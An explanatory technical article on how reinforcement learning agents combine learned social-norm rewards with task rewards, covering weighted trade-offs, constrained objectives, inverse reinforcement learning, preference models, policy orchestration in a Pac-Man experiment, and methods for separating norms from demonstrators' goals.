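# Combining Learned Social Norms with Task Reward in Reinforcement Learning Agents

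## What is a learned norm reward, and why add one to a task reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The designer writes the reward, usually to score progress on a task, such as parcels delivered, points won or distance covered. This task reward doesn't cover how people expect the agent to behave along the way. A delivery robot that earns one point per parcel loses no points for cutting across a flower bed or pushing into a queue, so training gives it no reason to avoid either. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) point out in *MORAL* that people who state a goal assume the usual norms still apply, but hand-written reward functions leave those norms out.

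One remedy is to write the missing norms into the reward by hand, one penalty at a time. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a case where this is difficult, because a driver balances many considerations at once and few people could specify how much each should count against the others. In practice the designer guesses some penalties, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour and guesses again. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that this search is half blind, that it leaves engineers to settle trade-offs that other people should decide, and that the single number it produces explains little afterwards. In their example, a robot breaks a vase. With one combined reward, its owner could learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With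 separate scores, the owner could learn that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%, and could then dispute that specific trade-off.

A learned norm reward replaces the hand-written penalties. The designer gathers evidence of acceptable behaviour, such as recordings of people or human judgements of the agent's behaviour, and fits a norm model to it. This model is a function that scores how well a state, an action or a whole episode complies with social norms. The agent trains on the model's output, the norm reward, alongside the task reward. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) recommends keeping the two reward sources separate so that the task designer can concentrate on measurable progress.

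*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much task success can differ from compliance with a social norm. In its grid world of cafés, shops and similar places, a newcomer runs errands in a community that enforces a hidden norm. A planner that ignored the norm completed every task and broke the norm every time. This was guaranteed, because the researchers designed each test so that the shortest path broke the norm. The language models' scores are more informative. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% on the task measure but finished the task without a violation in only 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, and in 90.7% once the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm.

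In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning agent, from scratch on each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, it completed all of its tasks. With them, its task score on familiar layouts fell to 10.7%, and it combined success with compliance in only 8.0% of episodes. A different penalty or longer training might have worked better, but the result shows that adding a penalty can ruin task performance without securing compliance. The simulation also made the norms easier to learn by marking each violation with an immediate public sanction. On a real lawn there is no such signal, so somebody has to build a model that supplies one.

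### What counts as a norm

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. Most are unwritten, and they usually appear as regularities in behaviour that social pressure maintains. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes norms from conventions, which carry no expected sanction when broken, and from moral rules, which people follow out of conviction regardless of what others do.

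A game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a task reward can leave out. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both wanted to cross the same junction first. The scoring rewarded crossing first, penalized changes of speed and heavily penalized collisions, but it did not specify who should give way. Yet in the best of 3,456 encounters among 96 people, one player held a constant speed and let the other accelerate through, and the outcome was clear early on. When the researchers told language models to put avoiding collisions first, the models collided less but behaved more timidly than people.

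Norms need not be useful, either. Li and colleagues deliberately made their norms arbitrary, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, so that a language model could not recall them from its training data. Human groups have plenty of such rules and punish people quite seriously for breaking them.

According to a review of *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri ties norms to expectations about what people do (empirical) and about what people think one ought to do (normative). A norm model trained on recordings of behaviour has evidence of the empirical kind, while one trained on people's verdicts has evidence of the normative kind. The two can differ. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) allows for behaviour that sanctions encourage although it is not the convention.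 For example, if everyone on a street drops litter but disapproves of littering, an agent trained on recordings would learn to litter, while one trained on survey answers would learn not to.

A high norm reward means only that behaviour resembles what some group did or approved of, not that it is right. Some of the NormGym rules, for example, reserve doors or seats for one social group. That does no harm in a toy world, but a norm model trained on records of a segregated waiting room would learn the same sort of rule and reward agents for following it. Peschl and colleagues concede that reward learning alone cannot settle which values an agent should have.

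### The formal vocabulary, and a route across a lawn

A state s describes the situation the agent is in, and an action a is something it can do there. The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the state. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing, with π(a | s) the probability that it takes action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

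J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r is the reward at step t, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and the discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count less.

With a norm model in use, every step produces two numbers, and the single reward becomes a reward vector:

R(s, a) = (r_task(s, a), r_norm(s, a))

Each policy then has two returns. For example, a robot carrying a parcel across a park might receive a task return of 10 and a norm return of −4 if it drives over the lawn. If it takes the path, the parcel arrives later, and the robot receives a task return of 7 and a norm return of 0.

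The vectors alone do not determine which route is better. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. In symbols, π is Pareto-optimal if there is no π′ with Jᵢ(π′) ≥ Jᵢ(π) for every objective i and Jᵢ(π′) > Jᵢ(π) for some i. Both routes are Pareto-optimal. A meandering route worth (6, −1) would not be, because the detour scores higher on both objectives.

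The usual way to choose among Pareto-optimal policies is a weighted sum. A trade-off weight w between 0 and 1 sets how much the norm counts against the task:

score = (1 − w) × task + w × norm

The lawn scores 10(1 − w) − 4w, which is 10 − 14w. The detour scores 7 − 7w. The lawn wins whenever 10 − 14w is greater than 7 − 7w, that is, whenever w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. At w = 0.4 the robot crosses the grass, by 4.4 to 4.2. At w = 0.5 it goes round, by 3.5 to 3. Its behaviour flips at the threshold and is otherwise indifferent to the weight. (Where the agent may not choose at random between policies, a weighted sum can also miss some reasonable compromises completely.)

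The threshold depends on the stakes of the task as well as on the norm. Suppose that the parcel becomes urgent and the task return for the lawn rises to 20. The robot now crosses for any w below 13/17, about 0.76, and the weight of 0.5 that used to protect the grass no longer does. A designer who finds this unacceptable can use a constraint, a condition that the policy must satisfy however much task reward a violation would bring:

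maximise J_task(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

J_cost is the expected discounted total of some cost, here 4 for crossing the lawn, and d is the limit. With d = 0, the robot takes the path even if the parcel is worth a thousand. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the common way of enforcing such a limit. The algorithm subtracts a multiple λ of the cost from the task reward, raising λ while the policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under. They interpret λ as the price of a violation. In a weighted sum, the designer sets λ and accepts whatever violations result, whereas under a constraint the designer sets the permitted amount of violation and training finds λ. Because the limit applies to an average, the robot may still cross the lawn occasionally when d is above zero.

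### Learning the norm score from demonstrations

One way to get the −4 in the example is to learn it from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from people or agents whose behaviour the designer considers acceptable. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from them a reward function that would explain the behaviour. However, far too many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal, but it doesn't distinguish acceptable behaviour from any other. Real people also make mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward under which everything they did was best.

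Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both troubles by assuming that people choose better trajectories more often, though not always. If R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory τ, then (leaving aside chance in the dynamics)

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards give equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely. If walkers in the park value the detour one unit more than the lawn, all things considered, the model expects about 73% of them to go round. The name comes from the principle behind the formula: among all the distributions that fit the demonstrations, choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preferences that the data do not call for.

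To fit the model, the designer lists features of a trajectory, such as metres of grass crossed and minutes taken, and gives each a weight. The algorithm predicts how much of each feature people would accumulate under the current weights and compares these totals with the demonstrators' totals. If the predicted total for grass is higher than the demonstrators' total, the algorithm lowers the weight on grass. It stops adjusting the weights when the two sets of totals match.

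Ziebart and colleagues tried this with over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips the model had not seen, its most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road. The improvement is modest, and the weights combine everything a driver cares about, including time, fuel, stress and any sense of what is proper, with nothing in the data that separates the norms from the rest.

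Much of the later work on norms has taken its demonstrations from software instead of the taxi drivers. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, wanted a Pac-Man player that does not eat ghosts. They produced the demonstrations by training an agent with a large penalty for eating ghosts, then made 3% of its moves random to imitate human mistakes. This tests whether the method can recover a norm, but in a favourable case, because the norm was already a number in a reward function.

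### Learning it from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. A person who could not steer a many-jointed robot through a crowd can still watch two clips and tell which robot was ruder. The standard way to turn such answers into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

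This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from. Fitting adjusts R to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Under this formula, a norm model that scores the detour 0 and the lawn −4 predicts that people shown both will prefer the detour 98% of the time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to clips of one or two seconds from Atari games and simulated robots, with human contractors as judges. The researchers compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where a gap in points predicts who will win. Because people make mistakes even on easy questions, they assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted agreement never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours, including driving with the flow of traffic,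 which is close to a social norm, although the study set out to teach tasks.

The formula assumes that everyone's answers reflect a single scale of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this assumption fails when preferences are circular or differ between people, and that pairwise answers alone cannot sort differing preferences into groups. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fitted scores then represent the closest set of preferences that a single scale can express. For norms, those preferences may match nobody's view. Suppose half the judges always prefer the detour and the other half do not care and answer at random. The detour wins 75% of the time, and the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. With w = 0.5, the robot that took the detour when the penalty for crossing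 the lawn was 4 now drives across it, and the judges who prefer the detour object every time.

Pukdee and colleagues note that the answers determine the scores only up to a constant, because adding the same amount to both sides changes no comparison. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero for this reason. In the park example, the constant can change the robot's route. Suppose the lawn takes five steps and the detour eight, and the designer adds one point per step to the norm model. Comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, but the norm return rises from −4 to 1 for the lawn and from 0 to 8 for the detour, so the threshold for w drops from 3/7 to 3/10. With a weight of 0.4, the robot crosses the grass under the original model and goes around it under the shifted one. A trade-off weight therefore means little without knowing how the designer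 has scaled both rewards.

### Where the norm and the task can meet

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that a task reward is useful even when demonstrations already contain good behaviour, because demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at the task itself, they make errors, and recording demonstrations for every part of the environment is impractical. An agent that also learns from the task reward can fill those gaps and may outperform the demonstrators. Noothigattu and colleagues distinguish three places to combine the two sources: the data, the reward and the policy.

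To combine the task reward and the norms in the data, the designer first trains an agent on the task reward alone and records its behavior, including its lawn crossings. The designer then pools these recordings with demonstrations by people who walk around the lawn. Inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data produces a single reward, and ordinary training on that reward produces a single policy. The ratio of agent recordings to human demonstrations sets the balance between task and norms, in place of a trade-off weight.

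The route example combined the norm and the task at the level of the reward. A separate norm model produces a reward, which is combined with the task reward in a weighted sum, and one policy trains on the total. A designer who changes the weight can keep the norm model but will generally have to retrain the policy. It may also be hard to tell from the trained policy whether the agent made a particular turn to deliver the parcel or to keep off the grass.

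The last option is to keep the two rewards separate and train one policy on each. A component called an orchestrator then chooses which policy acts at each step. Noothigattu and colleagues preferred this arrangement because it leaves a record of which policy was in control at each step, which the owner can check when the robot drives onto the lawn.

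## How can an agent switch between a norm-following policy and a reward-seeking one?

Policy orchestration keeps the two policies separate and lets an orchestrator choose between them. Noothigattu and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, proposed it in 2018 and presented a shorter version at the IJCAI conference as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019).

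Noothigattu and colleagues used Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to learn a reward from the demonstrations. They call it the constraint reward, although it is a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. Like the maximum-entropy method, the algorithm matches the demonstrators' feature totals, but it returns several candidate sets of weights. The designer inspects the policies these produce and picks one set. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the chosen reward then gives the constrained policy, π_C.

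The reward-seeking policy, π_R, comes from a separate Q-learning run on the task reward alone. Q-learning estimates a Q-value for each state and action. This is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the discounted best Q-value of the next state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The finished policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

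### How the orchestrator learns to choose

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it picked. In the contextual version, the player first sees features of the situation, and the best arm can depend on them. Here the arms are the two policies and the features describe the current state. Noothigattu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system by Laroche and Féraud, which assigned one policy to a whole episode without looking at the state.

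The orchestrator assumes that the expected payoff of each policy is a weighted sum of the context features. It has to learn the weights while it plays, and it does so by Thompson sampling:

1. For each policy, the orchestrator keeps a best estimate of the weights and a normal distribution around it that represents its uncertainty.
2. At each step, it draws one set of weights at random from each distribution, multiplies them by the current features, and hands control to the policy with the higher score.
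3. That policy acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the orchestrator computes a payoff.
4. It updates the estimate for the policy that acted and narrows the distribution.

The random draw makes the orchestrator explore. If the orchestrator has rarely tried a policy in some kind of state, that policy's distribution is wide, so the orchestrator sometimes draws a high score for it and selects it. The update regresses past payoffs on past contexts. If c is the context vector, the estimate for a policy is B⁻¹f, where f is the sum of c times the payoff over the steps at which that policy acted, and B is the identity matrix plus the sum of c cᵀ over the same steps.

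What counts as a payoff is the main technical change from a standard bandit:

payoff = w [ r_C + γ V_C(s′) ] + (1 − w) [ r_R + γ V_R(s′) ]

Here r_C and r_R are the constraint reward and the task reward for the step just taken, and s′ is the state it led to. V_C(s′) is the constraint reward that π_C would collect from s′ onward, and V_R(s′) is the task reward that π_R would collect. The user chooses the trade-off weight w (λ in the original).

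The orchestrator needs the value terms because an agent's choice changes the state, and therefore the rewards available later. An ordinary bandit needs only the immediate payoff, since playing one slot machine leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the parcel robot from the previous section reaches a fork where one track leads onto the lawn and the other goes around it. The first metre of either track crosses no grass and delivers no parcel, so both immediate rewards are zero and give the orchestrator no basis for choosing. With the value terms (and γ = 1), the lawn track scores 10(1 − w) − 4w and the detour scores 7(1 − w), which gives the same threshold of 3/7 as before. The orchestrator can therefore take the norm into account at the fork, while the robot can still avoid the lawn.

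The formula works here because the robot cannot change track after the fork, but before the fork it overestimates the payoff. V_R is the value if the reward-seeking policy stays in control from the next state on, and V_C is the value if the constrained policy does. A robot still approaching the fork therefore gets 10 for a future lawn crossing and 0 for a future detour. At w = 0.5 the payoff is 5, but crossing the lawn yields only 3 and the detour 3.5. An orchestrator that learns from such payoffs can overrate states just because they keep both options open. The problem disappears at w = 0, where the payoff is just the task return under π_R and π_R always wins, and at w = 1, where π_C always wins.

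### The Pac-Man experiment

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on a version of Pac-Man. The player collects 97 dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and loses one point per step. Two capsules in the corners make the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, when they move at half speed and the player can eat them for bonus points. The unstated norm, an artificial one, is not to eat ghosts. According to the researchers, following it lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370.

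The 100 demonstrations came from the error-prone software player described in the previous section, whose penalty was 1,000 points per ghost. The norm model's four features were the events that the game scores, apart from the cost of time. The table gives the weights it learned. Before using them, the researchers rescaled them to roughly the same total size as the game's rewards. The last column shows the weights rescaled to match that total exactly.

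| Event | Game reward | Learned weight (× 1/1000) | Learned weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.84 | about +2.7 |
| Winning | +500 | +55.07 | about +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −970.59 | about −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −234.34 | about −225 |

The method found the norm in the sense that the weight on ghosts eaten changed sign and became the largest of the four. But the feature list already included "ghosts eaten". A designer who doesn't know the norm in advance may leave out the relevant feature, and then no weight can express the norm.

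The weights are also only rough estimates of what each event is worth. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 games played by the reward-seeking policy, for which they knew the true reward. It returned +2.44, +138.80, +282.49 and −949.17 (again in thousandths), in the order of the table. They report that these weights lead to almost the same best play as the true ones, but the weights make a ghost worth twice as much as a win, while in the game a win is worth two and a half ghosts.

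Over 100 games, the reward-seeking policy averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best game of 2,144. The constrained policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or about three in total. The constrained policy's high score raises a doubt about the experiment, because orchestration was partly meant to make up for demonstrators who are poor at the task. This demonstrator had trained on the game's own rewards and played well. The constrained policy learned from it was already within about 100 points of the maximum possible without eating ghosts, which left little room for the orchestrator to improve the score.

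The researchers then trained orchestrators with different values of w for 100 games each and tested each one on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts up to w = 0.215 but almost none above 0.22. They describe this as a tipping point, which the rescaled weights partly explain. In the payoff formula, the immediate reward for eating a ghost is 200(1 − w) − 930w, which turns negative at w ≈ 0.18. The value terms presumably account for the difference between 0.18 and the observed tipping point.

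The threshold depends heavily on the rescaling. With the raw weights, the penalty for eating a ghost is 0.97 instead of 930, so the immediate reward would stay positive until w reached 0.995. The threshold also depends on the size of the ghost bonus. At w = 0.4, the setting the researchers used for their video of the agent, a bonus above roughly 620 points would make the immediate reward for eating a ghost positive again if the learned weights stayed the same. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a general version of this for a model agent with fixed weights. As the task becomes more valuable, the probability that the agent puts it before the rule of conduct approaches one, even in situations where people never reward that choice.

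For moderate weights above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to use π_R until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switch to π_C while any ghost was scared, and switch back when the timer ran out. This makes sense because the agent can break the norm only while a ghost is edible. The routine was also easy to learn, because the context had just two features, a constant and the distance to the nearest scared ghost. The designers had in effect given the orchestrator the information it needed to decide when to switch. They chose a small context to bring out this behaviour, and they note that a richer one is possible. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent can work out when a norm applies, which is most of the difficulty in a park or a hospital corridor.

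### What the record of switches is worth

Noothigattu and colleagues chose this arrangement mainly because it records which policy was in control. Because this orchestrator is simple, the owner can also see why it chose that policy. The record helps locate faults. If Pac-Man eats a ghost while π_C is in control, the fault is in the norm model or in the policy trained on it. If π_R was in control while a ghost was scared, the fault is in the orchestrator.

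However, the record shows only which policy was in control, and the researchers concede that the policies may not be interpretable. Theirs used a handful of features and a linear formula, so a reader could work through them, but a large neural network would be opaque, and nobody could tell from a log entry reading "π_C" why the agent turned left. Even in Pac-Man the entry is ambiguous, since π_C also earns reward for dots. The proportion of time under π_C doesn't measure compliance either, because in the routine above π_R can play most of the game without a violation.

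The log also omits the trade-off weight, w, which a user picks by hand. The logs of agents with weights of 0.21 and 0.23 look equally orderly, although the first agent eats ghosts and the second doesn't. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning the weight from demonstrations as future work, and a later section covers ways to set it from people's judgements.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, object that the method doesn't allow the constraints to be extracted and moved to another domain, and that it does not necessarily optimise both tasks together. The first objection is a little harsh for Pac-Man, where the ghost weight can be read directly. The second is more serious, because each policy was trained as though it would be in control for the entire game. A player that expects to eat ghosts has good reason to go out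 of its way for a capsule, but under the learned routine π_C takes over as soon as Pac-Man eats the capsule, so he never hunts the ghosts. A single policy trained on both rewards would take the capsule only when it needed protection. The value terms in the payoff improve the choice between the two policies at each step, but they cannot produce an action that neither policy would take.

### Is the constrained policy a norm policy?

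Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a more basic objection. Metanormative theory is the part of philosophy that studies what normative standards, such as those of morality and self-interest, have in common and how they differ. They argue that an agent's policy can be called moral only if a reward function represents the moral standard separately from the agent's other goals. The Pac-Man system has no such function. π_R serves the game's goals, and they accept calling it the rational policy. The reward behind π_C mixes game rewards with the intended moral penalty, so it represents neither standard, and they see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. They acknowledge that Noothigattu and colleagues never call π_C a moral policy, but they think the paper implies it.

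The learned weights support the factual part of this. A reward for the ghost norm alone would have one non-zero weight, but the learned reward has four, and the other three have the same signs as in the game. (Knoks and Slavkovik print the weight for winning as 0.5507, ten times the original 0.05507, which overstates how much of the game's reward is mixed in.) Because of these extra weights, the constraint reward does not measure compliance. If Pac-Man eats no ghosts, clears the maze and wins, the raw weights add up to about +331. If it eats no ghosts but immediately runs into one and loses, they add up to −234. A reward for the norm alone would give both games the same score.

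The mixture did little harm to behaviour, though. Clearing all the dots, winning and avoiding a loss together add about 565 on the same scale, while eating a single ghost subtracts 971. Leaving aside discounting, no success in the game can make up for eating a ghost, so an agent that follows this reward would rather lose. π_C therefore behaves almost as if the norm were absolute, which is consistent with its average of 0.03 ghosts per game.

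Mixing the demonstrators' goals with the norm was useful, because an agent trained only on a ghost penalty has no reason to eat dots or stay alive and could comply by standing in a corner. The rewards for dots and winning made π_C a competent player that an orchestrator could safely put in charge for 40 frames at a time. But the mixture also makes w harder to interpret. Raising w was supposed to give more weight to the norm, but it also replaces the game's own rewards for dots, wins and losses with the distorted ones from the demonstrations. In a new task, where the old goals no longer make sense, the policy would still pursue them. The next section covers several ways to separate the norm from the demonstrators' goals.

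Knoks and Slavkovik seem right about the word "moral", but a cleaner reward would settle less than their argument suggests. A function that only subtracted one point for each ghost eaten would be separate from the game's goals, as they require. Whether it deserved to be called moral would still depend on whether eating ghosts is wrong. They do not present their criterion as decisive, and they consider it a strength of the Pac-Man agent that it has a goal besides acting morally.

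### Later orchestrators

Several members of the IBM group then asked how people would make the trade-off. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) used small grids in which the agent loses 4 points or a little more for each move, loses 50 for each violation, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. One action in ten fails and produces a random move. They assumed that the task reward was known and learned only the penalties needed to explain the demonstrations, which avoids much of the blending in Pac-Man. They then computed a task policy, which ignores the penalties, and a constrained policy, which accounts for both the task reward and the penalties, and compared three ways of combining the two policies.

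The greedy orchestrator takes whichever action has the highest Q-value under either policy. Since penalties can only lower a Q-value, this amounts to following the task policy. The weighted average combines the two policies' probabilities for each action, using a weight set by hand, and samples an action from the result.

The remaining orchestrator uses multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model of how people choose between options that are good in different ways. Before every move, it deliberates in rounds. In each round, it randomly considers either the task or the constraints, using the weight as the probability. It calculates how much better or worse each action is by that criterion than the average of the others, and adds the difference to the action's running total. The totals fade slightly over time, and similar actions lower each other's totals. After a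 set number of rounds, or once one total is high enough, the agent takes the leading action.

This lets the agent favour a compromise, as people tend to do, which a weighted average of the two policies cannot. Suppose that the task policy gives three actions the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The middle action gets 1/3 at any weight. The other two always add up to 2/3, so at least one of them gets 1/3 or more, and the middle action is never the single most likely choice. Glazier and colleagues show that MDFT can make it the most likely choice. They also prove that MDFT can reproduce any choice probabilities if it may use as many attributes as there are actions. This flexibility has a drawback in a theory of human choice, because a model that can fit any pattern of choices does not predict which pattern will occur.

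In 100 random grids with 200 demonstrations each, the MDFT agent took shorter paths and violated fewer constraints than the weighted-average agent. Glazier and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the constraints, whereas for part of the time MDFT attends only to the constraints. Randomness may also explain some of the difference, because the weighted-average agent samples its moves from a probability distribution and so regularly makes poor ones. The MDFT agent builds up a preference before choosing, and at the extreme weights it takes the best action.

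The constrained policy in these grids already maximises task reward minus learned penalties, so mixing the task policy back in can only lower that total, whichever orchestrator does it. The reason to mix the two must be that people do so, but the experiment included no people. The researchers used an optimal planner to produce the demonstrations and measured how closely the resulting behaviour matched the planner's. They left tests with human decision makers for later.

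In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) placed the MDFT chooser inside a larger system called SOFAI. A fast solver proposes a move from past experience, and a supervising module either accepts it or calls on MDFT as the slow solver. The balance between goal and constraints can now change. In one version, MDFT attends only to the constraints once the agent has broken many of them, and in another it attends only to the goal once the route has become too long. The first version came closest to "human-like" routes over 1,000 runs in each of ten grids. But the researchers used MDFT itself as the stand-in for a human, so it is not surprising that a system containing MDFT resembled it more than the fast solver did.

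*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much the same group, added a risk-aversion setting to SOFAI. Raising it from lowest to highest increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and cut average violations per route from 1.75 to 0.94, though violations varied widely between routes (standard deviations of 3.2 and 2.2). The agent switches between quick and careful decisions, and the slow solver accounts for the norm by comparing each move's value with and without the constraints. Because the penalties were built into the grid rather than learned from demonstrations, the result can inform when an agent should stop to consider a norm but doesn't show whether it has learned the right one.

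All of these systems can still violate a norm if the reward is high enough. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes an orchestrator that first filters out certain actions. A router then chooses among the remaining actions using either a "virtue" policy, meant to keep up stable habits such as honesty, or a "utilitarian" policy, which aims at good outcomes. The design also includes a safe fallback. In Pac-Man, such a filter could block ghost-eating even when π_R is in control, however large the bonus. However, someone would have to know the rule to write the filter, and norms were learned from demonstrations because nobody had written them down.

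The router would learn by interacting with other agents, and Ghasemi and Crowley hope that an interest in long-term cooperation would teach it when each policy is appropriate. They present this as a concept and report no experiments. They suggest testing whether the good behaviour lasts when the incentives change and when the other agents change. The Pac-Man agent faced neither test. They also ask whether such a system can avoid turning all its ethical guidance back into a single number. The 2018 orchestrator could not, because it kept two policies and two rewards apart but learned to choose between the policies from one weighted sum of the rewards.

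## How can norms be separated from the goals that demonstrators were pursuing?

A person who walks around a lawn may be following a norm against stepping on the grass, or may want to pass the café on the far side. A recording of the walk is consistent with either motive or a mix of the two. The Pac-Man norm model had this problem on a small scale, because its weights rewarded dots and wins as well as leaving the ghosts alone.

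The ambiguity arises twice. Demonstrations already leave the demonstrator's total reward open, which is why *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed. But suppose the designer somehow knew the total exactly. It would still be a sum,

r_total(s, a) = r_goal(s, a) + r_norm(s, a)

and one can move any amount from one term to the other without changing the total, so behaviour that depends only on the total cannot reveal the split.

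People also overlook things, so someone who steps on a flower bed may not have seen it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows for this by collecting extra demonstrations after directing the person's attention to a neglected feature. It fits one reward to both sets of demonstrations but estimates separately for each set how closely the person was attending to each feature.

A designer who adds the mixed reward to a task reward can count the task twice. For the parcel robot, crossing the lawn scored 10 on the task and −4 on the norm, while the detour scored 7 and 0. Suppose the demonstrators were human couriers who cared just as much about speed. A reward that fit their behaviour perfectly would give the lawn 6 and the detour 7. If the designer uses this as the norm reward, the weighted sum for the lawn is 10(1 − w) + 6w, or 10 − 4w, and the sum for the detour is 7 at any weight. The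 robot now takes the detour only if w is above 3/4, up from 3/7. At w = 0.5, it used to take the detour, but now it crosses the lawn because the lawn scores 8 and the detour 7.

Demonstrators with other goals cause a different error. If the walkers were going to get coffee, the robot receives learned reward for passing the café, even when there is no lawn on its route.

### How people tell norms from desires

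People routinely separate norms from individual goals. To study how they do it, Tan and Ong (2019) showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. In one, a diner could return a tray or leave it on the table, and in the other a pedestrian could drop a piece of paper. A bystander then either objected or said nothing. Participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed and what each character wanted.

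Participants' belief in the norm fell when the diner left the tray and rose again if the bystander objected. Tan and Ong modelled this by treating desires as individual and norms as shared by everyone in the setting. A version in which norms affect both what people want and what they do predicted the littering judgements best, with a correlation of 0.93. Its correlation for the tray story was 0.94, but simpler versions did slightly better there, so the exact relation between norms and desires remains open.

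The study describes two kinds of evidence that a single walk does not contain. A shared norm should appear in the behaviour of people with different goals, and people object when others break it. Recordings of walkers who never meet a park keeper contain only the first kind.

### Ethics shaping

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate norms from goals by using data from people with varied goals. In their example, the designer of a supermarket robot can use recordings of people shopping or wandering about in any commercial district, which are cheaper to collect than recordings of expert shoppers. The method assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to achieve.

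It starts by estimating a human policy from the mixed data. For each state, it counts how often people took each action and subtracts the average count, which gives a score Δ(s, a). The human policy is then

P_H(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over the other actions j)

where C is the designer's confidence in the data, 0.95 in the experiments. The formula comes from earlier work on human feedback. It gives the probability that an action is the best one in that state, on the assumption that there is exactly one best action.

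Since the scores in a state add up to zero, each extra person who chooses one action over another multiplies that action's odds by C/(1 − C), which is 19. If six people go round the lawn and five cross it, the human policy assigns a 95% probability to going round.

The method compares this with the agent's current policy P_Q, which it gets by turning the agent's Q-values into probabilities. The measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

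D = Σₐ P_Q(a | s) ln [ P_Q(a | s) / P_H(a | s) ]

D is zero when the policies are identical and grows when the agent favours actions that people avoid. For a robot that crosses the lawn 90% of the time, against 5% in the human policy, D is about 2.4. The agent's reward for action a is the task reward plus one of these amounts:

- −c_n D, if the agent is more likely than people to take a, and P_H(a | s) is below a low threshold τ_n;
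- +c_p D, if the agent is less likely than people to take a, and P_H(a | s) is above a high threshold τ_p;
- zero in every other case.

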